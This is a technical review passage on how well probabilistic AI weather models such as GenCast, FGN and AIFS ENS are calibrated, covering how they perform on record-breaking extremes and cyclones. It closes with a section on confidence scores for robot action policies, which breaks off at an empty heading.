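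A narrow ensemble with members of 20, 21 and 22 °C has the same mean, 21 °C. Its members are closer to the outcome on average, with misses of 4, 3 and 2, but half the average gap between them is only 2/3. The ensemble's score is 2.33, which is worse because its members cluster around the wrong value. If the temperature had been 21 °C, the narrow ensemble would have scored 0 and the wide one 0.33.

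The ordinary CRPS of an ensemble divides the double sum by 2M² instead of 2M(M − 1). With two members, this halves the term that rewards spread, so a network trained on it would learn to make its forecasts too similar. The fair score of two members is zero when the outcome lies between them, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A network that scattered its members widely around the outcome would still score badly, because the members are random draws and both would land on the same side of the outcome about half the time, often far from it.

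However, if one of two members matches the outcome exactly, the fair score gives no penalty, no matter how far off the other member is. Lang and colleagues considered such matches more likely with the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up training, so they used a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. With this mixture, the penalty is 0.125 if the other member is 10 degrees from the outcome.

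The training score seems to matter more than how randomness enters the network. Some earlier weather models used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, and their ensembles were too narrow. Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026), in *U-Cast*, kept dropout but trained on the fair CRPS, and their forecasts were relatively well calibrated, with scores close to GenCast's. They attribute the earlier failures to training scores, such as squared error, that did not reward spread.

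### FGN: varied weights and four networks

Google DeepMind's FGN also makes two forecasts per training case and learns from the fair CRPS. Its randomness comes from a list of only 32 numbers, which applies to the whole globe and changes at each six-hour step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe the effect as a change to the network's weights:

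θ = θ* + Δε,

where θ* is the central set of weights, ε is the list of random numbers, and Δ is a learned matrix that converts those numbers into changes in the weights. Each draw gives a slightly different network.

Using the same random numbers everywhere helps nearby places vary together. The CRPS doesn't require this, because training applies it to one location at a time. Separate models for Paris and Versailles could both achieve the best possible CRPS and still predict different weather for the two places in the same forecast. FGN produces 87 million values per step from 32 random numbers, and Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places is connected. When they averaged the forecasts over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's on average.

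The developers also trained four networks separately, each from its own random initial weights. Each forecast uses one of the four from start to finish, so a 56-member ensemble has 14 forecasts from each network. Using four networks is the only part of FGN intended to represent epistemic uncertainty.

Someone with access to the ensemble members could examine how much the networks disagree by averaging each network's forecasts and comparing the averages. Suppose each network produces 14 members with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Even if the networks were identical, their averages would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 degrees (1/√14). Differences of 2 degrees would therefore mean that the networks really disagree, perhaps because the archive contains few similar days.

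| System | What makes the members differ | Can the spread express epistemic uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Starting conditions and random terms in the physics | Partly, for model errors that the random terms represent |
| GenCast | Fresh noise at each step, with altered starting conditions in the original tests | No, all members use the same trained network |
| AIFS ENS | Noise inside the network and altered starting conditions | No, all members use the same trained network |
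| FGN | 32 random numbers per step and four separate networks | Partly, through disagreement between the networks |

ECMWF describes the noise in AIFS ENS as representing "model uncertainty", but the term here refers to the range of weather that could follow from a given state, not to uncertainty about the network itself. FGN's four networks capture that second kind of uncertainty only partly, because they share a design and were trained on the same archive, so they may make the same errors.

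FGN's good average scores are also weak evidence that disagreement between its networks works as a warning. A smaller version with a single network still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so most of FGN's advantage comes from something other than using several networks.

### Two checks on the spread

The spread-skill ratio compares how far the members lie from their mean with how far the outcome does:

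spread-skill ratio = s / RMSE,

where s is the ensemble's typical standard deviation and RMSE is the root mean squared error of the ensemble mean. In a calibrated ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so the ratio is close to 1. A lower value indicates overconfidence.

A rank histogram shows where the outcomes fall among the members. If the members are 18, 20 and 25, an outcome of 24 has rank 3 of 4. If they are 20, 21 and 22, it has rank 4. Unlike the ratio, the histogram can show whether the misses fall above or below the members.

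Like overall coverage, a ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. Computing the ratio separately for forecasts with similar predicted spread can reveal them.

The results of both checks depend on the data used as the truth. Weather models are usually scored against a single analysis, and Price and colleagues point out that this favours narrow ensembles at short range. Just after a forecast starts, an ensemble whose members all equalled that analysis would score best, even though the analysis is itself uncertain.

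### Calibration in ordinary weather

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of air temperature two metres above land during 2022, up to five days ahead. ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble had a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short range and about 0.88 at 120 hours. If its errors had been unbiased and bell-shaped, its 90% intervals would have covered roughly 71% to 75% of outcomes at short range and 85% by day 5, but observed temperatures were above all fifty members far more often than below them.

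GenCast and FGN were close to calibrated in the same test, although grouping forecasts by predicted spread showed that GenCast was slightly overconfident when it predicted a wide range. At 72 hours, FGN's CRPS was 25% better than that of the raw physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 17% better. Testing on 2022 may have helped FGN a little, because its developers, Alet and colleagues, had used that year to check design decisions. But in their own test on 2023, they also found ratios close to 1 at all lead times, with GenCast slightly less well calibrated over the first five to seven days.

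These results depend heavily on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, the same kind of data that the developers had used in the final stage of training both models. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, both models were strongly overconfident, with ratios close to that of the physics-based ensemble. ERA5 has a coarser grid (about 31 kilometres, compared with 9), and the two datasets differ markedly in mountains. The models' spread therefore didn't account for the difference between two credible estimates of the same temperature.

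Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested forecasts against wind speeds measured at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, rather than against a gridded reference. The raw forecasts from both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS ENS were badly overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms. AIFS ENS was the worse of the two, and its CRPS was about 4% higher. Both did worse than a simple baseline made from each station's latest 50 observations.

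Part of the problem is that a forecast for a grid cell describes average conditions over a wide area, while a weather station may stand in a sheltered valley or on a ridge. AIFS ENS has cells about 30 kilometres across, so its spread leaves out much of this local variation. These figures describe the versions in use before ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026.

Higher in the atmosphere, that version of AIFS ENS had too much spread. Lang and Magnusson think this is probably because it starts from the same altered conditions as the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF had added singular vectors because the physics-based model had too little spread, but AIFS ENS makes smaller errors and may need smaller disturbances. Lang and colleagues reported better calibration in early tests with disturbances of a different size.

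Altering the starting conditions may also count some uncertainty twice. AIFS ENS was trained on unaltered starting states, which contain errors, so it may have learned to represent those errors with its internal noise as well.

### Correcting the spread with past errors

Weather services rarely issue raw ensemble output for a particular place. One established correction, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), uses past forecasts and outcomes to estimate how far the ensemble is off and how much its spread should change. For temperature, it replaces the members with a bell curve:

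Y ~ N(μ, σ²), with μ = a + bm and σ² = γ + δs²,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the ensemble. The numbers a and b correct the bias, while γ and δ, which can't be negative, correct the spread.

Suppose past forecasts for a town were 1 degree too cold, and the fit gives a = 1, b = 1, γ = 1.25 and δ = 1. For an ensemble with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected mean is 21 and the corrected standard deviation is √2.25, or 1.5. The 90% interval changes from 18.4–21.6 °C to 18.5–23.5 °C. With these values, EMOS widens a forecast less when its spread is already large, raising a standard deviation of 3 only to 3.2.

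Wessel and colleagues fitted such a formula, with an added seasonal term, separately for each grid cell and lead time, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. At 72 hours, it improved the CRPS of the physics-based ensemble by 14% and brought the spread-skill ratio close to 1. This suggests that much of the raw ensemble's overconfidence was systematic, since a few numbers per location could correct it.

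EMOS also narrows the apparent lead of the generative models. When Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS to ERA5 and scored the forecasts against it, the EMOS-corrected physics-based ensemble had a better overall CRPS than GenCast or FGN. Some of the generative models' advantage in the main test therefore probably comes from learning the peculiarities of the reference data, which EMOS can learn too.

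Wind speed can't be negative, so Kocsis and Baran used a bell curve cut off at zero. They refitted it for each station every day, choosing the parameters that gave the best CRPS over the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts from both ECMWF systems beat the baseline up to day 11, and the difference between the two systems became small. Some overconfidence remained.

Sixty days of light winds give little information about how wide the forecast range should be before a severe storm. EMOS also treats each place separately, so a service that needs joint probabilities for several places has to use another method to restore the statistical dependence between them.

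### Noise at small scales

An ensemble can have about the right spread at every location and still contain unrealistic weather maps. In *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon examined a year of GenCast forecasts from 2021 and measured how wind energy at the height of the jet stream was divided among weather systems of different sizes. At large scales, GenCast's spread grew much as it does in the real atmosphere. But in features smaller than about 400 kilometres, the energy looked like white noise, meaning random values with no connection between neighbouring points.

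In physics-based forecasts, the energy in the smallest features decreases as the forecast proceeds, but in GenCast it increased. Kim and Yoon also split the wind into a rotating part and a part that spreads out or converges. In the real atmosphere, the two parts have different strengths at certain scales, but in GenCast's small features they were equally strong, as they would be in random noise. A grainy pattern obscured the sharp edges of the jet stream. AIFS ENS and four versions of GenCast all showed the same flattening of small-scale energy.

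*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) likewise found small-scale energy building up in GenCast and AIFS ENS, whereas this energy declined in the physics-based ensemble and in NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional equation solver with machine-learned parts. The study links the build-up to the random numbers that GenCast and AIFS ENS draw independently for each grid point. This cause is plausible, but retraining a model with smoother noise would test it more directly.

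Lang and colleagues had run into a related problem while developing AIFS ENS. The model adds a predicted change to the previous weather state, and small errors in that change accumulated over many steps. They largely removed the effect by smoothing the previous state before adding the change.

Price and colleagues reported that GenCast's samples closely matched ERA5 in how much variation they have at each spatial scale. Their example was humidity at an altitude of about three kilometres, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with a fault in GenCast's winds near the jet stream. FGN doesn't draw separate noise for each point, but it also has small-scale flaws, such as a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the model's internal grid in some humidity maps.

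An average CRPS can miss such faults because it scores each point separately and small features contribute little to the total error. If a temperature forecast has a calibrated standard deviation of 1 degree at every point, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees raises the spread at each point to 1.005, which barely changes the CRPS. But if neighbouring points differ by about 0.1 degrees, the noise raises the predicted difference to about 0.17. Anyone using the forecast to see how sharply temperature or wind changes over a short distance would get mostly noise.

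Developers can find these faults by examining the energy at each scale directly. When Alet and colleagues did this for FGN's forecasts for 2022, they found that one of their trained networks sometimes produced unstable forecasts. They discarded it and trained a replacement from different random initial weights.

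## How reliable weather models are on unprecedented events

A model that is well calibrated over a year of ordinary weather can still fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data. The equations in a physics-based model apply to record temperatures as they do to any others, but a neural network learns only from past examples. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare the two approaches. AI models were competitive on extremes that are rare but present in the training data, and they mostly did better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks. The review found less evidence on record-breaking events, and most of it favoured physics-based models.

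The review left out preprints, however. Two preprints from October 2026 reached the opposite conclusion for record heat after comparing whole ensembles instead of single forecasts. One is by Wessel and colleagues, and the other is *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues.

### Single forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. They counted any later value beyond those limits as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events is far smaller, because a single heatwave adds a record for every cell and time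 at which it broke one.

One study compared three AI models that give single forecasts (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, which is also a single run. Over the whole year, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the difference was largest in the first few days. Forecasts for 2018 showed the same pattern.

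The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the models rarely predict values far beyond the most extreme ones in their training data. The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted about as many as occurred. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same archive, but did not test any.

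### Removing strong storms from the training data

A record-breaking event in one place may resemble events from other places in the training data, so a more controlled test is to remove the relevant examples and retrain the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), where a "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. They trained one version of an AI model called FourCastNet on the full archive and another without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested both on category 5 storms. The two versions were about equally accurate on weather in general, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting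 them in that basin.

The same group then studied the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region, yet GraphCast predicted it up to eight days ahead, according to Messori and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can forecast an event that is new to a region if similar extremes have happened elsewhere.

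Studies of local records don't clearly show whether a model can predict unprecedented events. London passed 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but the training archive contains many 40 °C days in hotter places. A model that predicts such a record may be applying what it learned from another region, which is easier than predicting a storm stronger than any in the archive.

Climate change can also produce starting conditions unlike those in a model's training data. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) tested early AI models on the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam, altering the starting conditions to resemble a warmer future and using a physics-based model as the reference. One of the AI models, SFNO, lost almost the entire effect of the warming within 24 hours. No observations of that future exist, so the result is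 evidence against SFNO only if the physics-based model is reliable under those conditions.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison uses only the cases in which a record occurred. Scoring forecasters only on such days favors those who predict records too often, because false alarms on other days don't affect the score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

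Suppose that the temperature on a certain kind of summer day follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the local record is 40 °C. A forecaster who always predicts the correct mean, 38 °C, has a root mean squared error of 2 degrees over all such days, but 3.2 degrees on the 16% of days that break the record. A forecaster who always predicts 41 °C does better on the record days, with an error of 0.9 degrees, but worse over all days, with an error of 3.6 degrees.

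The mean forecast of 38 °C is 3 degrees too low on a day that reaches 41 °C and 5 degrees too low on one that reaches 43 °C. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore argue that errors that grow with the margin don't prove that a model has a cap. Single-forecast AI models usually predict an average, and even an ideal average would show the same pattern.

This doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. A single physics-based run is more like one random draw from the possible outcomes. In the example, random draws from the correct bell curve would also be about 3 degrees too low on average on record days, and their scatter would raise the error to 3.8 degrees, more than the mean forecast's. HRES's smaller errors on record days therefore need another explanation. HRES may have had better information or predicted extremes too readily, or the AI forecasts may have been lower than the true average.

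Wessel and colleagues found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of heat-record cases in 2022. They say this is because a single run doesn't shrink towards the average. But a random member of a calibrated ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time, so HRES must also have differed from the ensemble in some other way. One possible reason is its finer grid, which had about half the ensemble's spacing at the time.

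Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that HRES did predict heat records too often. One of them was the lead author of the study that favoured HRES. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on forecasts of records in 2022, made one to ten days ahead. The table gives their heat results as rounded counts per 100 records that occurred.

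| Model | Records predicted | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

HRES predicted roughly the right number of cold and wind records and still missed fewer of them than any of the AI models, so overprediction can't explain those results.

The models' ranking depended on the score. When Biegert and colleagues counted only record-breaking days, HRES generally came first. On a weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES was clearly the worst at longer lead times and Aurora was generally the best, but this score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. After they used the outcomes to recalibrate each model's forecasts, HRES no longer led consistently. Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models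 contained similar information about records and differed mainly in calibration.

A user who buys protection whenever the forecast exceeds the record has a total cost of 152C + 47L per 100 heat records with HRES and 38C + 73L with Aurora, where C is again the cost of protection and L the loss without it. HRES is cheaper if C is less than about 23% of L. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of temperature and wind extremes, where HRES was worth more when protection was cheap and ECMWF's AI model was worth more when it was expensive.

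Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and also counted false alarms. They shifted each model's forecasts up and down to vary how readily it predicted a record. For any share of records caught, HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast. This is stronger evidence for HRES than the errors on record days, but it may depend on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking.

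### Ensembles on the heat records of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between an average and a single run. In their test on 2022 temperatures, Wessel and colleagues also scored forecasts of heat records, again defined by the ERA5 maximum for 1979 to 2017. The results in the table use ECMWF's operational starting states as the truth, and one row shows the physics-based ensemble after EMOS correction.

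| Ensemble | Records that occurred per 100 predicted | Improvement in Brier score for records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 148 | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based with EMOS | 72 | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 94–96 | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | about 97 | 24% | 9–17% |

The number of records an ensemble predicts is the sum of the probabilities it gives for a record across all cases. The raw physics-based ensemble predicted too few records, and EMOS overcorrected and predicted too many. FGN and GenCast came close to the right number, and when they predicted a record, the temperatures they gave were also well calibrated.

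The alarming figures in the last column are the hardest to interpret because they again cover only cases selected by their outcome. In a calibrated 50-member ensemble, about 2% of all outcomes lie above every member, but the share is higher among records. If the ensemble always gives a record a 16% chance, about 12% of records will lie above every member, and if it always gives a 5% chance, about 36% will. The shares for FGN and GenCast are therefore compatible with good calibration. The 148 in the first column is better evidence against the raw physics-based ensemble because it takes every forecast into account.

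Van Velthoven and colleagues went further beyond the records. They compared four AI ensembles, including FGN and a small version of GenCast, with the physics-based ensemble on a coarse 1.5-degree grid, two to ten days ahead. They took the records from 1979 to 2021 and measured how deep each new record was:

d = (x − r)/s,

where x is the new value, r is the old record, and s is the standard deviation of that month's maximum from year to year. If the old record is 40 °C and s is 1.5 degrees, a temperature of 43 °C has a depth of 2.

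To score these forecasts without creating a forecaster's dilemma, they used a version of the CRPS that replaces every value below the record with the record itself, in both forecast and outcome. Suppose the record is 40 °C and an ensemble's three members predict 38, 41 and 43 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, this ensemble scores 0.33, while an ensemble with every member below 40 °C scores 2. If the temperature reaches only 36 °C, the first ensemble scores 0.33 for its false alarm and the second scores 0.

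When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and record depth. Their advantage grew with depth for heat, but for wind it shrank with greater depth and longer lead times. Some of the improvements came mainly from cases where no record occurred, so a better score doesn't always mean that a model correctly forecast more records.

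Part of the growing advantage for heat came from the physics-based ensemble predicting too many deep records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records. The two studies used different reference data, baselines and grids. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat-record cases by Wessel and colleagues' definition, and ECMWF's operational starting states contained 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the advantage of GenCast and FGN became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours.

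FGN's Brier score for records measured at 5,778 weather stations was 10% better than that of the physics-based ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. But about half of the station records exceeded every member of each AI ensemble, and 62–63% exceeded every member of the physics-based one. The raw output of all three therefore warrants caution when used to forecast for a particular place.

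This is good evidence that AI ensembles can predict local heat records, but almost all of it comes from 2022 weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues also studied 2022, so their results don't show whether the advantage would hold in another year. Wessel and colleagues tested an ERA5-trained version of GenCast on 2020. It clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when forecasts were scored against ERA5, but came last when they were scored against the operational starting states.

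Hundreds of thousands of grid-cell records can come from a modest number of heatwaves, and one well-predicted heatwave can determine the result for a region. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, GenCast's Brier score for records was only 1–2% better than the physics-based ensemble's. FGN's training data ran through 2021, so some of the records Wessel and colleagues counted may not have exceeded every value in that data. ECMWF has since halved the grid spacing of its physics-based ensemble, which may have changed the comparison.

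### Better cyclone tracks, but weak winds

The worst winds of a tropical cyclone occur in a small area near its centre. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. For storms in 2025, they compared FGN and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did so for 78%.

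This score includes only members that contained the storm. On average, the storm appeared in 79% of FGN's members and 66% of the physics-based ensemble's, so leaving out the other members probably doesn't explain FGN's lead. The study covered only storms that formed, so it doesn't measure how often each ensemble predicted a storm that never formed. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention a benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles in the comparison.

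The two AI ensembles, FGN and GenCast, underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles' rank histograms of wind speed near the storms were U-shaped, which means their spread was too small. The actual wind speed was especially often higher than every member's forecast. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread. At long lead times all three histograms were nearly flat, but most of the storms had died out by then.

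A model may forecast winds that are too weak because of its training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the AI models' winds still resembled ERA5's after further training on ECMWF's operational data. Although their storms were too weak, the models reproduced the link between strong winds and low pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. For a city like Acapulco before Hurricane Otis, a better wind forecast would have been more useful than a better track forecast.

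*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Low coverage on extreme days

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, checked prediction intervals from GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM for 2022 to 2024. For forecasts five days ahead, the raw 90% intervals contained the actual outcome less often than they did overall on days when temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile for the place and date. Asch and colleagues conclude that the models do not correctly represent the likelihood of extremes.

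Low coverage on extreme days isn't enough to show that a forecaster is miscalibrated. A forecaster who always issues the climatological range from the 5th to the 95th percentile covers 90% of all days and is perfectly calibrated, but covers 0% of the days above the 95th percentile.

An informed forecaster does better on the hottest days, but its 90% intervals still cover fewer than 90% of them. If temperatures and forecast errors both follow bell curves, and the errors have half the standard deviation of the temperatures, perfectly calibrated 90% intervals cover only about 76% of the days above the 95th percentile. Some loss of coverage is inevitable because picking days by their outcome favours those that turned out hotter than expected.

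Picking days by their forecast avoids the problem. For example, across all forecasts that gave the temperature about a 30% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile, it should have done so about 30% of the time.

Asch and colleagues' results for all days don't have this flaw. The raw intervals were usually too narrow, but part of the shortfall in coverage may come from the reference data, because the study used ERA5 as the truth for temperature, while GenCast and AIFS ENS received their final training on ECMWF's operational data.

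### Can a weather model signal that it is extrapolating?

GenCast, AIFS ENS and FGN generate possible weather outcomes, and a user would have to derive from them a signal that the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. One candidate is the disagreement between the average forecasts of FGN's four networks. The studies by Wessel, Van Velthoven, Chalumeau and their colleagues scored FGN's ensemble as a whole and did not test whether this disagreement identifies bad forecasts. FGN's ensemble spread around cyclones was too small even with all four networks included, so their disagreement can't have captured all of the error there.

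This signal would also miss any errors that the networks share. Zhang and colleagues found that different AI models' predictions of records were positively correlated, and inferred that the models tend to make errors on the same events. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because correct predictions of the same records would also be correlated.

A novelty score would compare the current weather with the training data directly. The simplest version raises an alarm whenever any variable goes outside its training range at any location. In Zhang and colleagues' data for 2020, an average of about 222 land grid cells broke a heat record at each of the two times of day they checked, so this alarm would go off almost constantly. It would also miss new combinations of familiar values, such as high heat and strong wind that had never occurred together. Drawing the smallest convex region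 around all the training examples takes combinations into account, but with so many variables, almost any new day is likely to fall outside it.

A useful novelty score would therefore have to measure how unfamiliar the weather is in a particular region, as Keller and colleagues did for a robot's camera images. Researchers would then have to show that forecast errors grow with the score. Even a good score might give little warning, because the atmosphere may look ordinary five days before a record heatwave.

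Users can also count how many ensemble members exceed the local record. For heat in 2022, this gave roughly the right total number of records with GenCast and FGN. A high count indicates that the weather may be unusual, but it doesn't show that the forecast is less reliable than normal. If a model has the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues suspect, few or no members will exceed the record even when the actual weather does.

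Forecasters can more easily check for disagreement with a physics-based model, because ECMWF runs both kinds of ensemble, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping both. In an example from Wessel and colleagues, the temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 36 or 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to values near it. The disagreement would have been a useful warning, but a forecaster who assumed that physics-based models are always better at predicting record-breaking events would have trusted the wrong ensemble.

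The AI and physics-based forecasts can agree and both be wrong. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that the leading AI models get their training data, and usually their starting conditions, with the help of physics-based models. If the starting analysis underestimates a storm, as the early estimates of Otis did, both forecasts may be too weak. A weather service could test whether disagreement is a useful warning by checking in archived forecasts whether the outcome falls outside the AI ensemble's 90% intervals more often when the two ensembles disagree than on other days with the same spread.

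## What a robot model's stated confidence measures

A robot policy doesn't normally output the probability that it will complete its task. Researchers therefore derive a confidence score from its outputs, which are either sampled movements or probabilities for possible next actions. This score mostly measures how much the policy's choice of movement varies, so it can be high even when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a movement that fails.

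### How a policy produces a chunk of actions

Most recent policies output a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Diffusion policies produce it by removing noise from random numbers. Newer VLAs such as π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, as *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) notes. In training, developers mix a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated chunk). The straight path from ε to A has the velocity A − ε, and the network learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, the camera images and the instruction. To choose a movement, the policy starts with fresh noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction.

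Suppose the action is a single number, the distance to move sideways in centimetres, and its value is 5 in every demonstration. The correct velocity is 4 for a starting value of 1, so ten steps of 0.4 lead to 5. It is 7 for a starting value of −2, and ten steps of 0.7 again lead to 5. If the value is instead −5 in half the demonstrations, the network learns the average velocity at each point. Ideally, starting values above zero then end at 5 and those below zero end at −5.

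The model does not output a probability for the resulting movement. One can calculate its probability density in principle, but Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, consider this too computationally demanding to be practical when the output contains many numbers.

Token-based VLAs such as OpenVLA work more like language models. OpenVLA describes each action by seven numbers, and it divides the range of each number into bins, which it treats as words in a vocabulary. The network gives every bin k a score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

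p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j).

The robot then moves according to the most probable bin for each of the seven numbers. These probabilities are easy to read off, but they refer to the next action, not the whole task. They also depend on how finely the developers divided each number's range. If ten neighbouring bins out of 256 share the probability equally, each has only 10%, although all ten describe nearly the same movement.

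### Several good movements or real doubt

The variance of a robot's sampled paths can be higher when the robot will succeed than when it will fail. Suppose a robot has to pass a wide box. Half of its sampled paths go 30 centimetres to the left and half go 30 centimetres to the right, so their standard deviation is 30 centimetres, yet both routes are safe. A second robot's samples are spread evenly between 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres right. Their standard deviation is only about 6 centimetres, but all of them hit the box.

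In their 2025 study of failure alarms, Römer and colleagues used entropy instead, which measures how many distinct options the samples cover:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. With bins 5 centimetres wide, the first robot's samples fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit. The second robot's fill four bins and have 2 bits, so entropy ranks the two robots correctly.

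Römer and colleagues calculate the entropy separately for each future step in the chunk and add up the results, because covering all combinations of steps would take far too many samples. The score is therefore the same whether paths stay on one side of the box or switch sides halfway, as long as half the samples are on each side at every step.

Entropy also rises with the number of good options. A robot that is equally likely to pick up any of eight identical cups has an entropy of 3 bits, more than the robot about to hit the box. In the 2026 study, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues compared this entropy score with success rates on ten long household tasks in simulation. For two of three policies, tasks with higher entropy had somewhat lower success rates, with rank correlations of −0.31 and −0.14. For the third, tasks with higher entropy had somewhat higher success rates, with a correlation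 of 0.29.

*LM-X* (2026) takes another approach, training a flow-matching policy to predict the size of its own velocity errors. For a predicted velocity v, a target u and a predicted log-variance ρ, the training penalty is

½ exp(−ρ)(v − u)² + ½ρ,

which is smallest on average when exp(ρ) equals the expected squared error. This still doesn't fully separate doubt from choice. At the start of sampling, the mixture is pure noise and gives no hint of whether the demonstrator went left or right. Unless other inputs reveal the side, the expected error includes the whole gap between the two routes. *LM-X* itself acknowledges that the estimate doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

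### Samples that agree on a wrong movement

In the sideways-movement example, every demonstration ended at 5 centimetres. If the target moves to 9 centimetres but the network's output doesn't change with the camera image, every sample still ends at 5 and misses the target, even though the samples have no variance and no entropy.

Lee and Har (2026) describe a robot making this kind of mistake in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They tested π0.5 on simulated tasks in which objects had moved or changed appearance. In one run, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been in the training demonstrations.

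They also measured how well the variance among five sampled chunks separated failed runs from successful ones. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher variance than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one group of tests with moved objects, where 79% of runs failed, the AUROC was 0.484, so the samples were evidently no more scattered in failed runs than in successful ones.

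However, the scatter among samples usually did give a warning. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 over twelve groups of tests and was 0.943 in the group that included the misplaced bowl. Wide scatter is some evidence of trouble on these tasks, but narrow scatter is poor evidence that the robot will succeed.

### Disagreement between versions of a policy

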